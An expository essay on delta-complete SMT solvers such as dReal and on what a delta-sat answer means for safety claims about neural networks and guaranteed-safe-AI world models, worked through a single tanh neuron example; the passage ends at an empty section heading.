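# Whether satisfiability up to a numerical perturbation is good enough for AI safety claims

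## What a solver answers when it allows a numerical tolerance

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves things about programs and machines. It aims to prove that a trained network never does some forbidden thing on any input in a given range, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. Most such proofs concern the real-valued model of the network, which is the function it would compute in exact arithmetic.

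Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh, and the machines they control often obey equations with sines, exponentials or derivatives. Some solvers for these problems are allowed to loosen every constraint by a small positive number, delta. They report either that no violation exists or that one exists once the constraints are loosened by delta. The first answer proves the property. The second answer's usefulness to someone deciding whether a system is safe is much less obvious.

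### Safety as a search for a bad input

To check a safety property, a verifier searches for a solution to the unsafe formula, which states that some allowed input makes the system break the property. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, write such a query as the existence of an input x and an output y with N(x) = y and P(x, y), where N is the network. For a safety check, P describes the unwanted combinations of input and output. A solution is a counterexample to the property. Refuting the formula, which means showing that it has no solution, proves that the property holds for every allowed input.

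The same method works for systems that change over time. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) encodes a run of n steps as a sequence of states. The first is a permitted starting state, each later state follows from the one before it under the system's dynamics, and the last is unsafe. If no such sequence exists, the system cannot be in an unsafe state at step n, but it could still reach one at step n + 1.

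A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that make a formula true, where the formula consists of equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". It reports "sat" if such values exist and "unsat" if they don't. The solver cannot try every real number, so it needs either algebra or numerical bounds that hold over whole intervals.

### What an exact solver can decide

Whether an exact solver can exist depends on which functions appear in the formula. In 1948, the logician Alfred Tarski published a proof that one algorithm can decide every first-order statement about the reals that uses only addition, multiplication and order. Networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise, can be described in these terms. Verifying them exactly is NP-complete, so it is possible but slow in the worst case.

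Real arithmetic with sine, by contrast, is provably undecidable. Sine equals zero at exactly the integer multiples of π, and a formula can use this regular spacing to define the integers. *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, explains that with addition and multiplication, a formula can then express any polynomial equation over the integers. No algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has an integer solution.

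The theorem needs variables that range over the whole real line, however, because sine has only finitely many zeros on a bounded interval. Safety queries normally bound every variable. The companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012), left the bounded case with sine open. Karimov and colleagues report an unpublished result of Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie that sine on a bounded interval is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Both 2012 papers draw a "sharp contrast" between an undecidable exact problem and a decidable approximate one, but for sine the contrast is less clear than it looks, because the exact problem is unbounded and the approximate one is bounded. The contrast does hold for bounded formulas if they can include arbitrary computable functions and constants. Gao and colleagues construct constants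 that encode whether a given program ever halts, and testing whether such a constant equals zero would solve the halting problem.

Tanh and the sigmoid are both built from exp; for example, tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ). Nobody has proved that real arithmetic with exp is undecidable. Tarski asked whether it is decidable, and in 1996 Macintyre and Wilkie gave an algorithm that works if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Roughly, the conjecture limits the algebraic relations that can hold among numbers and their exponentials. If the conjecture fails, the algorithm might run forever, but it still never returns a wrong answer. *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) proves decidability by a new route but still assumes the conjecture, which *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) also treats as unproved.

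Isac and colleagues proved that deciding verification questions for networks with a set of activation functions that includes ReLU, sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to deciding real arithmetic with exp. Tarski asked whether that arithmetic is decidable, and the question is still open. Exact verification of tanh networks in general has therefore not been proved possible or impossible.

Without a tolerance, a solver may have to determine whether a quantity is exactly zero or slightly above it. Computing more digits will eventually settle the question if the quantity is positive, but if it is exactly zero, every approximation leaves both possibilities open and the computation never stops. Schanuel's conjecture would guarantee that whenever such a quantity is zero, there is an algebraic explanation that a program can find, but a solver that allows a tolerance doesn't need to find it.

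### Loosening the constraints by delta

Gao and colleagues begin by putting the formula into a standard form. Every variable ranges over a bounded interval, and every constraint becomes an equation f(x) = 0. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 turns into

g(x) − v = 0,

where v is a new variable, a "slack" variable, that ranges from 0 up to some number larger than any value g can reach. If g(x) is zero or positive, v can take the same value and the equation holds. If g(x) is negative, no permitted v fits. For a strict inequality the interval for v leaves out zero. The result is a list of clauses, all of which must hold, and each clause offers one or more equations of which at least one must hold.

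The delta-weakening replaces every equation f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ delta. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 correspondingly becomes g(x) ≥ −delta. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) uses the inequality form directly and points out that the difference between strict and non-strict inequalities no longer matters after the weakening. The intervals for the variables do not change, so a solver cannot use values outside the allowed inputs. Equivalently, the weakening has a solution exactly when the equations can be solved after replacing each zero on the right-hand side with a constant between −delta and delta, which may differ between equations.

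The solver then gives one of two answers:

- **Unsat**: the original formula has no solution.
- **Delta-sat**: the delta-weakening has a solution.

A solver is delta-complete if it always stops and correctly returns either unsat, meaning the original formula has no solution, or delta-sat, meaning the weakening has one. Anything that solves the original formula also solves the weakening, so at least one of these answers is always correct. Both are correct when the weakening has a solution but the original does not, which Gao and colleagues call the "grey area". The solver may then return either, even though unsat is more informative. An unsat answer applies to the original formula however large delta is, whereas delta-sat leaves open whether the original has a solution. The 2012 papers argue that delta-sat exposes a fragile system either way.

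The proof that delta-complete procedures exist shows how the tolerance lets a solver avoid deciding whether a value is exactly zero. The procedure lays a grid over the bounded inputs, fine enough that no function in the formula changes by as much as delta/4 between a point and its nearest grid point. It evaluates each function at every grid point to within delta/8, then checks whether the computed values lie within delta/2 of zero wherever the formula needs a zero. If some grid point passes, the true values there are within 5delta/8 of zero, so the weakened formula has a solution. If every grid point fails, then at each one some clause has all its functions at least 3delta/8 from zero. Those functions change by less than delta/4 between the grid point and the points nearest to it, so they stay more than delta/8 from zero and the original formula has no solution.

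The relaxed problem is NP-complete for formulas with functions such as exp and sine, under a technical limit on how deeply the functions are nested. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete. For formulas with differential equations, the relaxed problem becomes PSPACE-complete, a class believed to be harder. *Verisig* (2018), which treats systems with neural network controllers, applied the idea to sigmoid networks by rewriting the network as a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with discrete jumps. Determining which outputs such a network can produce, called reachability, is then decidable up to delta, and a similar result holds for tanh.

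A grid is impractical once there are more than a few inputs, so solvers search with boxes. A box assigns an interval to each variable, and the first box is the whole allowed region. Interval arithmetic gives a range that contains every value a function takes on the box. If that range excludes zero for an equation that must hold, the box contains no solution and the solver discards it. Often the solver can discard part of a box, which is called pruning. For example, given x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4], the half with y between 2 and 4 puts x − y² between −15 and −2, so the solver shrinks y to [0, 2]. When pruning stalls, the solver splits the box in two and searches each half separately. It answers unsat when no boxes remain. It answers delta-sat when it reaches a box so small that the functions stay within delta of zero everywhere in it, and it returns that box, or a point in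 it, as the witness. An ordinary Boolean solver chooses which equation to satisfy in each clause.

Gao and colleagues proved that this search is delta-complete exactly when the pruning step never enlarges a box, never discards a true solution, and keeps only boxes where interval arithmetic cannot rule out a zero. The second condition makes unsat answers trustworthy, and the third does the same for delta-sat answers. Without the third, pruning could return the point x = 1 for the equation x² + 1 = 0, where the left side equals 2. *dReal* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) describes an open-source solver of the same name that implements the scheme for polynomial, trigonometric, exponential and other functions.

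### One neuron and three thresholds

The smallest useful example is a network with one input and one neuron, tanh(x), for x between −2 and 2. Its output rises with x and reaches its maximum at x = 2, where it is about 0.96403. Let the property be that the output stays below a threshold t. The unsafe formula states that some x in [−2, 2] has tanh(x) ≥ t, and in standard form it reads

tanh(x) − t − v = 0, with x in [−2, 2] and v in [0, 1].

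Let delta be 0.001, the default precision of dReal. The weakened formula is then solvable exactly when some allowed x has tanh(x) ≥ t − 0.001, so the solver may accept an x for which tanh(x) is up to 0.001 below the threshold t.

The margin of a property is the smallest distance, over all allowed inputs, between the system's behaviour and a breach. Here it is t minus 0.96403. Three thresholds give three different situations:

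| Threshold t | Margin | Inputs that break the property | Inputs that satisfy the weakening | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.00597 | none | none | unsat only |
| 0.9641 | 0.00007 | none | about 1.987 to 2 | unsat or delta-sat |
| 0.9640 | none; violated by 0.00003 | about 1.9996 to 2 | about 1.986 to 2 | delta-sat only |

At t = 0.97 the loosened threshold is 0.969, which the neuron still never reaches. Delta-sat would be false, so a delta-complete solver has to answer unsat. At t = 0.9640 the property fails, but only for inputs very close to 2. Unsat would be false, so the solver has to answer delta-sat, although the witness it returns may come from the wider range and need not violate the property. At t = 0.9641 the property holds by less than delta, so either answer is correct.

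For this query, the solver must return unsat if the margin is above delta and delta-sat if the property is violated. If the margin is positive but no larger than delta, it may return either answer. The margin can be compared directly with delta because the query has a single constraint, whose error is in the same units as the output.

Gao and colleagues call a formula delta-robust if the weakening does not change whether it is true. The formulas for 0.97 and 0.9640 are delta-robust, but the one for 0.9641 is not. A delta-complete solver gives the exact answer on delta-robust formulas, so delta-sat means that a genuine solution exists. But for any class of bounded formulas whose truth is undecidable, delta-robustness is undecidable too, so there is no general way to tell which formulas are delta-robust.

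In the middle case, two delta-complete solvers can give different answers, depending on how they compute their bounds. Interval arithmetic on a single tanh can be accurate enough to give an upper bound of 0.96403 over all of [−2, 2]. A solver with that bound can rule out an output of 0.9641, so it discards its first box and answers unsat, even though the margin is about fourteen times smaller than delta. A solver with looser bounds may keep splitting until it reaches a small box near x = 2 and then answer delta-sat, with a witness that satisfies only the loosened constraint.

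## The argument that approximate systems need only approximate answers

At a threshold of 0.9641, the single neuron satisfies its property, but a delta-complete solver may still answer delta-sat. Gao and colleagues argue that this answer is useful anyway. If small perturbations would make a system unsafe, they write, it "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". On this view, even when the original formula has no solution, delta-sat tells an engineer that the system is either unsafe or that a disturbance of size delta would make it unsafe. They suggest choosing delta to match the error that the system should tolerate.

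The argument covers both the n-step search for an unsafe state and the use of invariants. An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave, so it proves safety for any number of steps. To check a proposed invariant, the solver looks for a state that breaks one of these conditions. An unsat result confirms the invariant. A delta-sat result means that the set is not an invariant, or that a small numerical perturbation would stop it from being one.

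Gao (2014), in *Descriptive Control Theory*, puts the case more strongly. Gao considers, as an example, whether a process that starts at x = 0 and follows a differential equation can reach x = 1. He loosens the starting point, the dynamics and the end point, each by its own error bound, and calls the loosened formula "what really matters in practice".

### Noise and decidability in hybrid systems

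The argument is older than delta-complete solvers. In the 1990s, researchers proved that for certain simple classes of hybrid systems, no algorithm can always decide which states a system can reach. Their proofs encode a computer's entire run in one exact trajectory, and the slightest disturbance ruins the encoding. *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (Asarin and Bouajjani, 2001) describes a resulting "folklore conjecture" that undecidability comes from extreme sensitivity and never occurs in real systems.

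Fränzle (1999) made the conjecture precise in *Analysis of hybrid systems*. The paper presents a method for proving safety that can fail only on systems whose safety depends on "the complete absence of noise". Fränzle considers such systems to be of no practical interest.

Asarin and Bouajjani add noise to the dynamics. Where the exact system moves from state x to f(x), the noisy system may move to any point within ε of f(x) at each step. They then let ε shrink and keep only the states that remain reachable at every positive noise level. A system is robust if these are the same states that it reaches with no noise. Without noise, a program can confirm that a state is reachable by finding a trajectory to it, but may search forever if there is none. Under vanishing noise, a program can confirm only that a state is unreachable. A robust system has the same reachable states in both cases, so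 running both searches in parallel always gives an answer. Without the assumption of robustness, Asarin and Bouajjani proved, reachability under vanishing noise is undecidable in general.

Ratschan (2002), in *Efficient Solving of Quantified Inequality Constraints over the Real Numbers*, applied the idea to formulas. The algorithm stops whenever small changes to a formula's constants leave its truth unchanged. "x² + 1 ≥ 0 for all x" meets this condition. "x² ≥ 0 for all x" is also true but does not, because it becomes false if the zero on the right is increased slightly.

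Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, argue that an algorithm that decides the robust cases is sufficient for engineering, because manufactured objects always deviate from their mathematical description and engineers already design for this. Their algorithm may run forever on the other cases, but it must never return a wrong answer. A delta-complete solver, by contrast, always stops but may leave the question open.

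In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000), Henzinger and Raskin set out to refute the conjecture, which they attribute to Fränzle. In their version of a "fuzzy" system, a state is robustly reachable only if a tube of trajectories leads to it, all with the same events at slightly different times. They adapted the earlier undecidability proof so that each computation occupies a tube of positive width, and showed that reachability is still undecidable for rectangular automata, a class of hybrid systems in which each variable's rate of change lies within a fixed interval.

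Both sides are right, because they mean different things by a small perturbation. Henzinger and Raskin ignore behaviour that occurs only on isolated trajectories, whereas Asarin and Bouajjani allow new errors at every step, and these can accumulate. Asarin and Bouajjani remark that this small difference in definition drastically changes the complexity. Henzinger and Raskin's tube result also doesn't contradict the decidability theorem of Gao and colleagues, which applies to a fixed number of steps, bounded variables and a delta that the user sets in advance. Henzinger and Raskin require only that the tube has some positive width, however small, and they distinguish this from fixing a finite precision, which often does make such problems decidable. But their result does rule out the general argument that real-world noise is enough by itself to give an algorithm for safety over an unlimited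 run.

Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, extend the positive results to systems that follow polynomial differential equations for a bounded time. They call a system robustly safe if it starts in the safe region and is strictly inside it at every later moment, even when it starts on the edge of the permitted starting set. Every such system has a symbolic proof that a computer can find and others can check independently. Their algorithm also takes a delta, which here is a required distance from the unsafe region and may vary over time. It returns either that the system is robustly safe or that it fails to keep that distance, and it may return either result when both are true. A result of robustly safe is stronger than unsat because it guarantees some margin at all times after the start, though that margin can be smaller than delta.

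Platzer and Qian's definition requires no margin at time zero, and a toy example shows why. A cart must stay between −2 and 2. The controller sets its velocity to −1 at position 1 or above, to +1 at −1 or below, and to any value from −1 to 1 in between. Each choice lasts at most half a unit of time, so a cart that starts at 0 always stays within 1.5 of the centre. To prove safety for any number of steps, Platzer and Qian take the whole range from −2 to 2 as the invariant and check that one step from anywhere in it ends inside it. This includes starting at −2, where the cart is about to move inwards but has no margin from the unsafe region. A criterion that requires a margin from the first instant rejects this proof. For the same reason, a solver that loosens the constraints may answer delta-sat here for every delta, even though a cart that starts at 0 never gets closer than half a unit to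 either limit.

### What the argument needs

To conclude from delta-sat that a system is unacceptable, an engineer has to grant three things:

1. The model's error is at least delta.
2. Loosening a constraint by delta corresponds to something that could physically happen.
3. Engineers should reject a system that such a change would make unsafe.

The claim about the model's error is often true of equations that describe a machine, because friction, wind and sensor readings can easily be off by more than 0.001 in ordinary units. It is false of constraints that hold by definition, such as a counter that increases by one at each step.

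Where the argument holds, it also weakens an unsat answer, because unsat covers only the original formula. Suppose that the neuron's output in the real machine can differ from the model's by 0.001. At a threshold of 0.9641, the machine can then break its limit even though the solver can still return unsat. To account for model error, engineers therefore need to write an error budget into the formula before running the solver, and get unsat on that formula. The error budget is the total error from sensors, actuators, arithmetic and modelling that the safety claim should survive. Gao makes a similar point about positive properties such as stability, saying that engineers want to solve the strengthened versions of these problems "rather than the precise ones".

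Whether a loosened constraint describes a physical event depends on the constraint. In the n-step formula, an equation for each step sets the next state equal to f(x). Loosening that equation by delta lets the next state differ from f(x) by up to delta, a difference that a gust of wind could cause. This is almost exactly the noise that Asarin and Bouajjani study.

But delta-weakening works on the formula as written and loosens every constraint independently. Franek and colleagues point out that two logically equivalent formulas can therefore differ in robustness, since the same quantity may occur twice in one of them and each occurrence can shift on its own. Suppose a car brakes if the gap ahead is at most 10 metres and accelerates if it is more than 10. The unsafe formula describes the car doing both at once, which is impossible because no gap is both at most 10 and more than 10. After loosening,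 a gap of exactly 10 satisfies both conditions, and the solver may answer delta-sat. The formula is the same whether both rules read one stored number or each has its own sensor. With one stored number, no sensor error of any size could make the car do both. With separate sensors, the perturbation is physically possible and the warning is a good one.

Even a perturbation with a clear physical meaning has to match the real disturbance. Platzer and Qian describe an object that starts at rest at x = 0, accelerates at a rate of 1, and must never go below zero. If its velocity is too low by any constant amount ε, its position is t²/2 − εt, which is negative at first. If the velocity error instead grows with time as t/4, the position is 3t²/8 and the object stays safe. The system's robustness therefore depends on whether the real disturbance can be present at the start. An engineer has to find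 that out from the machine. Platzer and Qian say that the correct notion of perturbation for a safety problem is not so clear.

The remaining claim is that engineers should reject any system that such a change would make unsafe. This is most convincing when the change is likely and the harm severe. But the weakening allows every constraint to be wrong at once and in the worst direction, however improbable that is. Fränzle's paper already ignored noise effects of low probability, and showed that safety then becomes fully decidable. And when the query concerns an invariant, delta-sat may show only that the proposed proof is fragile, which would be a poor reason to reject the cart's controller.

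All three claims matter for calling the system defective, but withholding approval requires much less. If whoever wants to deploy a system must show that it is safe, a delta-sat answer means that this attempt has failed to do so, whatever the reason. A mistaken refusal leads to a delay, another run with a smaller delta, or an unnecessary redesign.

None of this supports approving a system as "safe within delta" after a delta-sat answer. The phrase implies that no violation exceeds delta, but delta-sat doesn't limit the size of violations. With the neuron's threshold at 0.5, its output exceeds the threshold by as much as 0.464. The solver must answer delta-sat, just as it must at 0.9640, where the largest violation is 0.00003. To show that no violation exceeds delta, the solver would have to refute a different formula, that some allowed x has tanh(x) ≥ t + delta. Tolerating small violations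 would still need its own justification. The model's imprecision doesn't provide one, because uncertainty about a system that may already break its limit doesn't make the system safer.

### Two ways in which a learned model is approximate

A trained neural network computes an exact function, even though it only approximates its task. A network that estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image may be wrong by a metre, but its weights are fixed numbers after training, and they define one exact function. Whether that function ever exceeds a threshold on a given set of inputs has a definite answer, and noise in the training data does not make that answer less definite. The argument that approximate answers about neural networks must be good enough because the networks are approximations confuses error in the task with inexactness in the function.

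The neuron's breach at a threshold of 0.9640 is tiny but real. It may well be harmless, for instance if somebody rounded the threshold to a convenient number. In that case, the remedy is to raise the threshold openly and prove the new property. Hardware also introduces rounding errors, and perturbations of that size can make a controller fail even if it has an exact proof. Those errors are a reason to add margin, but they don't justify overlooking a violation.

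Gao and colleagues make an exception for theorem proving, where they write that one-sided errors are "not directly useful since no robustness problem is involved". A theorem concerns exact mathematical objects, which are not subject to noise. They advise running the solver on the negation of the theorem. An unsat result proves the theorem, and after a delta-sat result the user tries a smaller delta. This may never succeed. In Ratschan's example, the theorem x² ≥ 0 is true, but its loosened negation requires only that x² be below delta, which x = 0 satisfies for every positive delta.

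The statement "for every x between −2 and 2, tanh(x) is below 0.9641" is also a theorem about an exact function, and so is the corresponding statement about a network with a million weights. Gao and colleagues don't discuss networks, but their exception seems to apply to any property of a network taken on its own. For such a property, delta-sat leaves the question undecided at this delta.

The robustness argument becomes relevant again when the network controls a physical system. A formula for a drone contains approximate equations for its motion and exact equations for its network, and a single delta loosens both. A witness in which the air pushes the drone slightly off course is a plausible scenario, but the robustness argument does not justify accepting a witness that depends on the network computing an output its weights do not produce. Separate error bounds for the motion and the network,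 as in Gao's example of a process moving from 0 to 1, would at least distinguish the two kinds of error.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the error in the world model

The same question arises on a larger scale in proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation. All three kinds of guarantee hold relative to the world model.

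The proposal accepts that the world model will be approximate, but restricts the direction of the error. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate, which means allowing at least everything that could really happen. For example, if the true friction of a road lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the model might allow anything from 0.2 to 0.6. A proof that no harm occurs in the model then also holds for the road. This kind of approximation supports approval because the error is part of the statement that the verifier proves. A solver's delta does not, because an unsat result shows only that the original formula has no solution, and the loosened formula may still have one.

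Critics doubt that anyone can build a useful sound overapproximation for the settings that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the 2024 paper, describes Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Andrew Dickson, who wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, as the most substantive critics. One critic, quoted in the comments on that post, calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible without being vacuous. The comments also include the question of how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model loose enough to include everything people might do will probably also include disasters that could never happen, and then the verifier can prove nothing. The objection is strongest for AI systems that deal with people, since something like a drone's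 aerodynamics is much easier to model.

Some supporters concede part of this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that agents should learn world models that can be formally analyzed, and cites research on learned models whose abstraction error can be measured. Measuring this error could replace merely asserting that a model is wrong by at least delta. But a proof needs an upper limit on the error that holds in every relevant situation, which an average over past data would not provide.

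*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that learns the rules of small puzzle environments by acting in them. It writes the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and proves which states it can and cannot reach, including by sequences of actions it has never tried. Lean guarantees that the conclusions follow from the learned rules, but not that the rules fit the environment, which the system tests by further interaction. If a prediction fails, the failure can be traced to a particular assumption because the rules are explicit. So far the method works where actions are discrete and their results are immediate and visible.

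The clearest evidence for the critics comes from *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), which tested formal models that language models had written from descriptions of situations. Of 135 formal models of games, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. In games, the language models tended to add structure that the situation did not support, such as an extra level of bidding. In open-ended situations, most of them left out relevant structure, such as a person with a stake in the outcome. A verifier computes which states are reachable from the formal model it receives, so these errors change the safety result, and "a correct planner cannot compensate" for them. The formal models were compared only with reference models, and no one had yet run the planned comparison with human annotators, so 28 out of 135 is a rough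 guide to how many were correct, though it is far below the 134 that passed the mechanical checks.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that safety cannot be reduced to prediction error, because it depends on whether the model stays faithful enough for the decisions that rely on it. This is a problem for the robustness argument, which treats a model's error as a number to be compared with delta. That works for an error in a friction coefficient but not for a person missing from the model, because no delta will add a missing variable to a formula. With an error of that kind, unsat proves the safety of the wrong system, and delta-sat may only show how fragile the wrong system is.

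## Why a delta-sat answer may settle nothing

Even with a perfect model of a system, a delta-sat answer may leave open whether the property holds, whereas an unsat answer proves it for the real-valued model, whatever delta the user chose. Gao and colleagues describe this as a one-sided error.

An unsat answer depends on the solver computing its bounds correctly. In *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) report that while building dReal, they found that a standard C library returned a value above 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592) in one rounding mode. A wrong bound can make a solver discard a box that contains a violation. They therefore had dReal turn its search into a proof that a separate program checks. The checker could not confirm every unsat answer, because some basic facts about nonlinear functions are hard to prove symbolically, even though they are easy to establish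 numerically.

### One answer for three situations

For the neuron tanh(x) with delta = 0.001, a solver may answer delta-sat when the property fails, as it does at threshold t = 0.9640, or when it holds by a margin no larger than delta, as it does at t = 0.9641. It may also answer delta-sat when t is exactly tanh(2), so that the output reaches the threshold at x = 2 but never exceeds it.

If the maximum output is exactly t, "the output stays below t" is false but "the output never exceeds t" is true. The unsafe formula for each property has solutions once the solver loosens it, however small delta is, so lowering delta will never distinguish the two cases.

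The witness may not help either. At x = 1.99 the output is about 0.9633, which is less than 0.001 below all three thresholds. The solver could return this input for all three, including t = 0.9640, where real violations exist. Each time it would be a spurious witness, one that satisfies the loosened constraint but not the original.

Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026) found in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* that formulas with a delta-sat answer often have no solution, so reading delta-sat as "probably unsafe" can be a mistake. They compared their new solver with dReal and others on 2,512 benchmark formulas. With delta at 0.001, dReal answered unsat on 643 formulas and delta-sat on 558. The new solver proved that 226 of those 558 (about 40 percent) have no solution. Only 9 formulas got delta-sat from the new solver and unsat from dReal. The benchmarks are not neural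 network queries, so the proportion could be quite different for networks.

dReal's results barely changed when delta dropped to 10⁻⁹. This suggests that many of the 226 formulas are within a billionth of having a solution, or exactly on a boundary. Part of the explanation may be what each solver loosens. dReal loosens every constraint, while the new solver applies delta only where a function such as sine or exp makes an exact check difficult, and it treats polynomial constraints exactly. The car that brakes at a gap of at most 10 metres and accelerates above 10 gives a formula with no sine or exp in it. The new solver would answer unsat, where dReal may answer delta-sat for every delta.

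### Unsat does not measure the margin

A solver run with a delta of 0.001 may answer unsat even when the safety margin is far smaller than 0.001, so an unsat answer does not establish a margin of 0.001.

The grid procedure in the 2012 decidability proof answers unsat only when the margin is above delta/8, which is 0.000125 when delta is 0.001. At t = 0.9641 the neuron's margin is only about 0.00007, so the procedure must answer delta-sat.

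Solvers that split boxes don't guarantee such a gap, so one with good bounds on tanh can answer unsat at t = 0.9641. With slightly better bounds, it can also answer unsat at t = 0.96403, where the margin is about 0.0000024, or roughly 1/400 of delta.

To certify a margin m, an engineer has to include m in the formula and refute the statement that some allowed x has tanh(x) ≥ t − m. Suppose m is 0.001. For t = 0.97, the threshold becomes 0.969 and the neuron's output stays almost 0.005 below it, so the solver must answer unsat, which proves a margin above 0.001. For t = 0.9641, the threshold becomes 0.9631, which the neuron's output can exceed, so unsat would be false. The solver still applies its own delta on top of m, so it must answer unsat only if the true margin is above m + delta.

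*Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020) uses a similar shift for another purpose. The method evolves controllers together with functions that prove them safe, and it tests each candidate on sample states before calling dReal. Because unsat and delta-sat can both be correct answers for the same formula, the candidate must satisfy each inequality at the samples with a slack of at least delta. If a candidate has more than that slack everywhere, the loosened formula has no solution and dReal must answer unsat. The sample test makes inconclusive answers less likely, but the method doesn't certify the slack, because it tests the slack only on samples and dReal checks the original inequalities.

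### How an open question gets reported as a result

The terms used with these solvers make it easy to report delta-sat as "counterexample found". Gao and colleagues write that the certificate for delta-sat provides a counterexample, though they acknowledge in the same sentence that the system might be unsafe only under a perturbation. dReal's option for printing its witness is called "produce models", but in logic a model is a true solution. In one example from dReal's documentation, the problem is to find x, y and z between 0 and 10 such that sin(x) + cos(y) = z. The output is a narrow interval for each variable, with no mention of delta.

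A spurious delta-sat answer does no harm in some uses. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) trains a network to act as a barrier, a function of the system's state whose zero level the system can never cross to reach an unsafe state. dReal searches for states where the candidate fails, and these become new training samples. A spurious failure only adds a sample, and the final certificate still depends on an unsat answer. In a safety report, the same state would count as evidence of a failure that may not exist.

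The opposite mistake is to run the network on the witness, see no violation and dismiss the delta-sat answer as a false alarm. At t = 0.9640 the network does violate the property, but only about 3 percent of the inputs that satisfy the loosened constraint break it, so the solver can easily return a harmless one. Reporting the network as "safe up to delta" on that basis would hide a real violation.

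In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) avoided both mistakes by putting undecided cases in a separate category. They studied a small tanh network that estimates a car's distance to a lane marker from a 16 by 16 pixel image. No formula describes every image of a road, so they trained a second network, a decoder, on 10,000 simulated images. Given a distance and an angle, the decoder generates the image the camera would see from that position. The first network then estimates the distance from this image, and the property to verify is that the estimate is within 0.25 metres of the true distance.

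The first experiment divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and analysed each cell separately. This took about 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. A second experiment allowed an error of 0.5 metres and added a variable for breaks in the painted line.

| Experiment | Cells | Unsat | Sat | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact line | 400 | 218 | 56 | 126 |
| Line with breaks | 242 | 89 | 88 | 65 |

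The results depend heavily on how the unknown cells are counted. Counting the 126 unknown cells in the first experiment as safe would make the network look safe in 86 percent of cells, although the proofs cover only 55 percent. Counting them as failures would raise the number of failing cells from 56 to 182. Serrano and colleagues say that one can rerun dReal on such cells with a smaller delta, but that this may never produce a definite answer.

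Their sat column is harder to interpret. dReal doesn't distinguish between sat and unknown, so they must have separated the two some other way. Before calling dReal, they evaluated the networks at the centre of each cell, and a bad estimate there is a confirmed failure. They do not explain how they sorted the other cells. The 218 proofs are more reliable, although they cover only the images that the decoder generates, which are similar but not identical to those from the simulator.

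### Checking the witness

The quickest way to follow up a delta-sat answer is to evaluate the witness. This is simple for a network on its own, because the formula's equations only define each neuron's value in terms of earlier ones. An engineer can keep the witness's input, throw away the solver's approximate values for everything else, and recompute the output.

Interval arithmetic makes the check rigorous. If the whole output range is at or above t, the violation is real, and if it is all below t, the witness is spurious. If the range straddles t, the engineer needs more digits. At t = 0.9640, the output at x = 2 is between 0.964027 and 0.964028, which proves a violation. Evaluating x = 1.99 proves only that this particular input does not cause a violation.

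Computing more digits does not always settle whether a formula holds. As Gallego-Hernández and colleagues point out, no algorithm can decide in general whether given values satisfy a formula with functions like sine, because the formula may hold only at an exact value that a computer can only approximate. In the boundary case, the computed range for tanh(2) − t contains zero at every precision. A person can see that the difference is zero because the same expression appears twice, but numerical bounds cannot prove it.

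Running the network normally on the witness takes less computation and tests the deployed network directly. *DelBugV* (2023) presents a tool for debugging verifiers that does this when one verifier answers sat and another unsat. The tool evaluates the network on the assignment that came with the sat answer. If that assignment violates the property, the verifier that answered unsat is faulty. Otherwise, the one that answered sat is faulty.

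That rule works only for exact answers. If one solver returns delta-sat with a spurious witness and another returns unsat, both can be correct, as at t = 0.9641. An ordinary run also rounds numbers, so it is weak evidence about the real-valued model when the violation is as small as the rounding error.

A spurious witness can be a good place to start a search. At t = 0.9640, moving from 1.99 in the direction that raises the output leads to a violation near 2. But if the search finds nothing, the property remains unproved, because evaluating individual points cannot cover a whole range of inputs.

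### Proving that an exact solution exists

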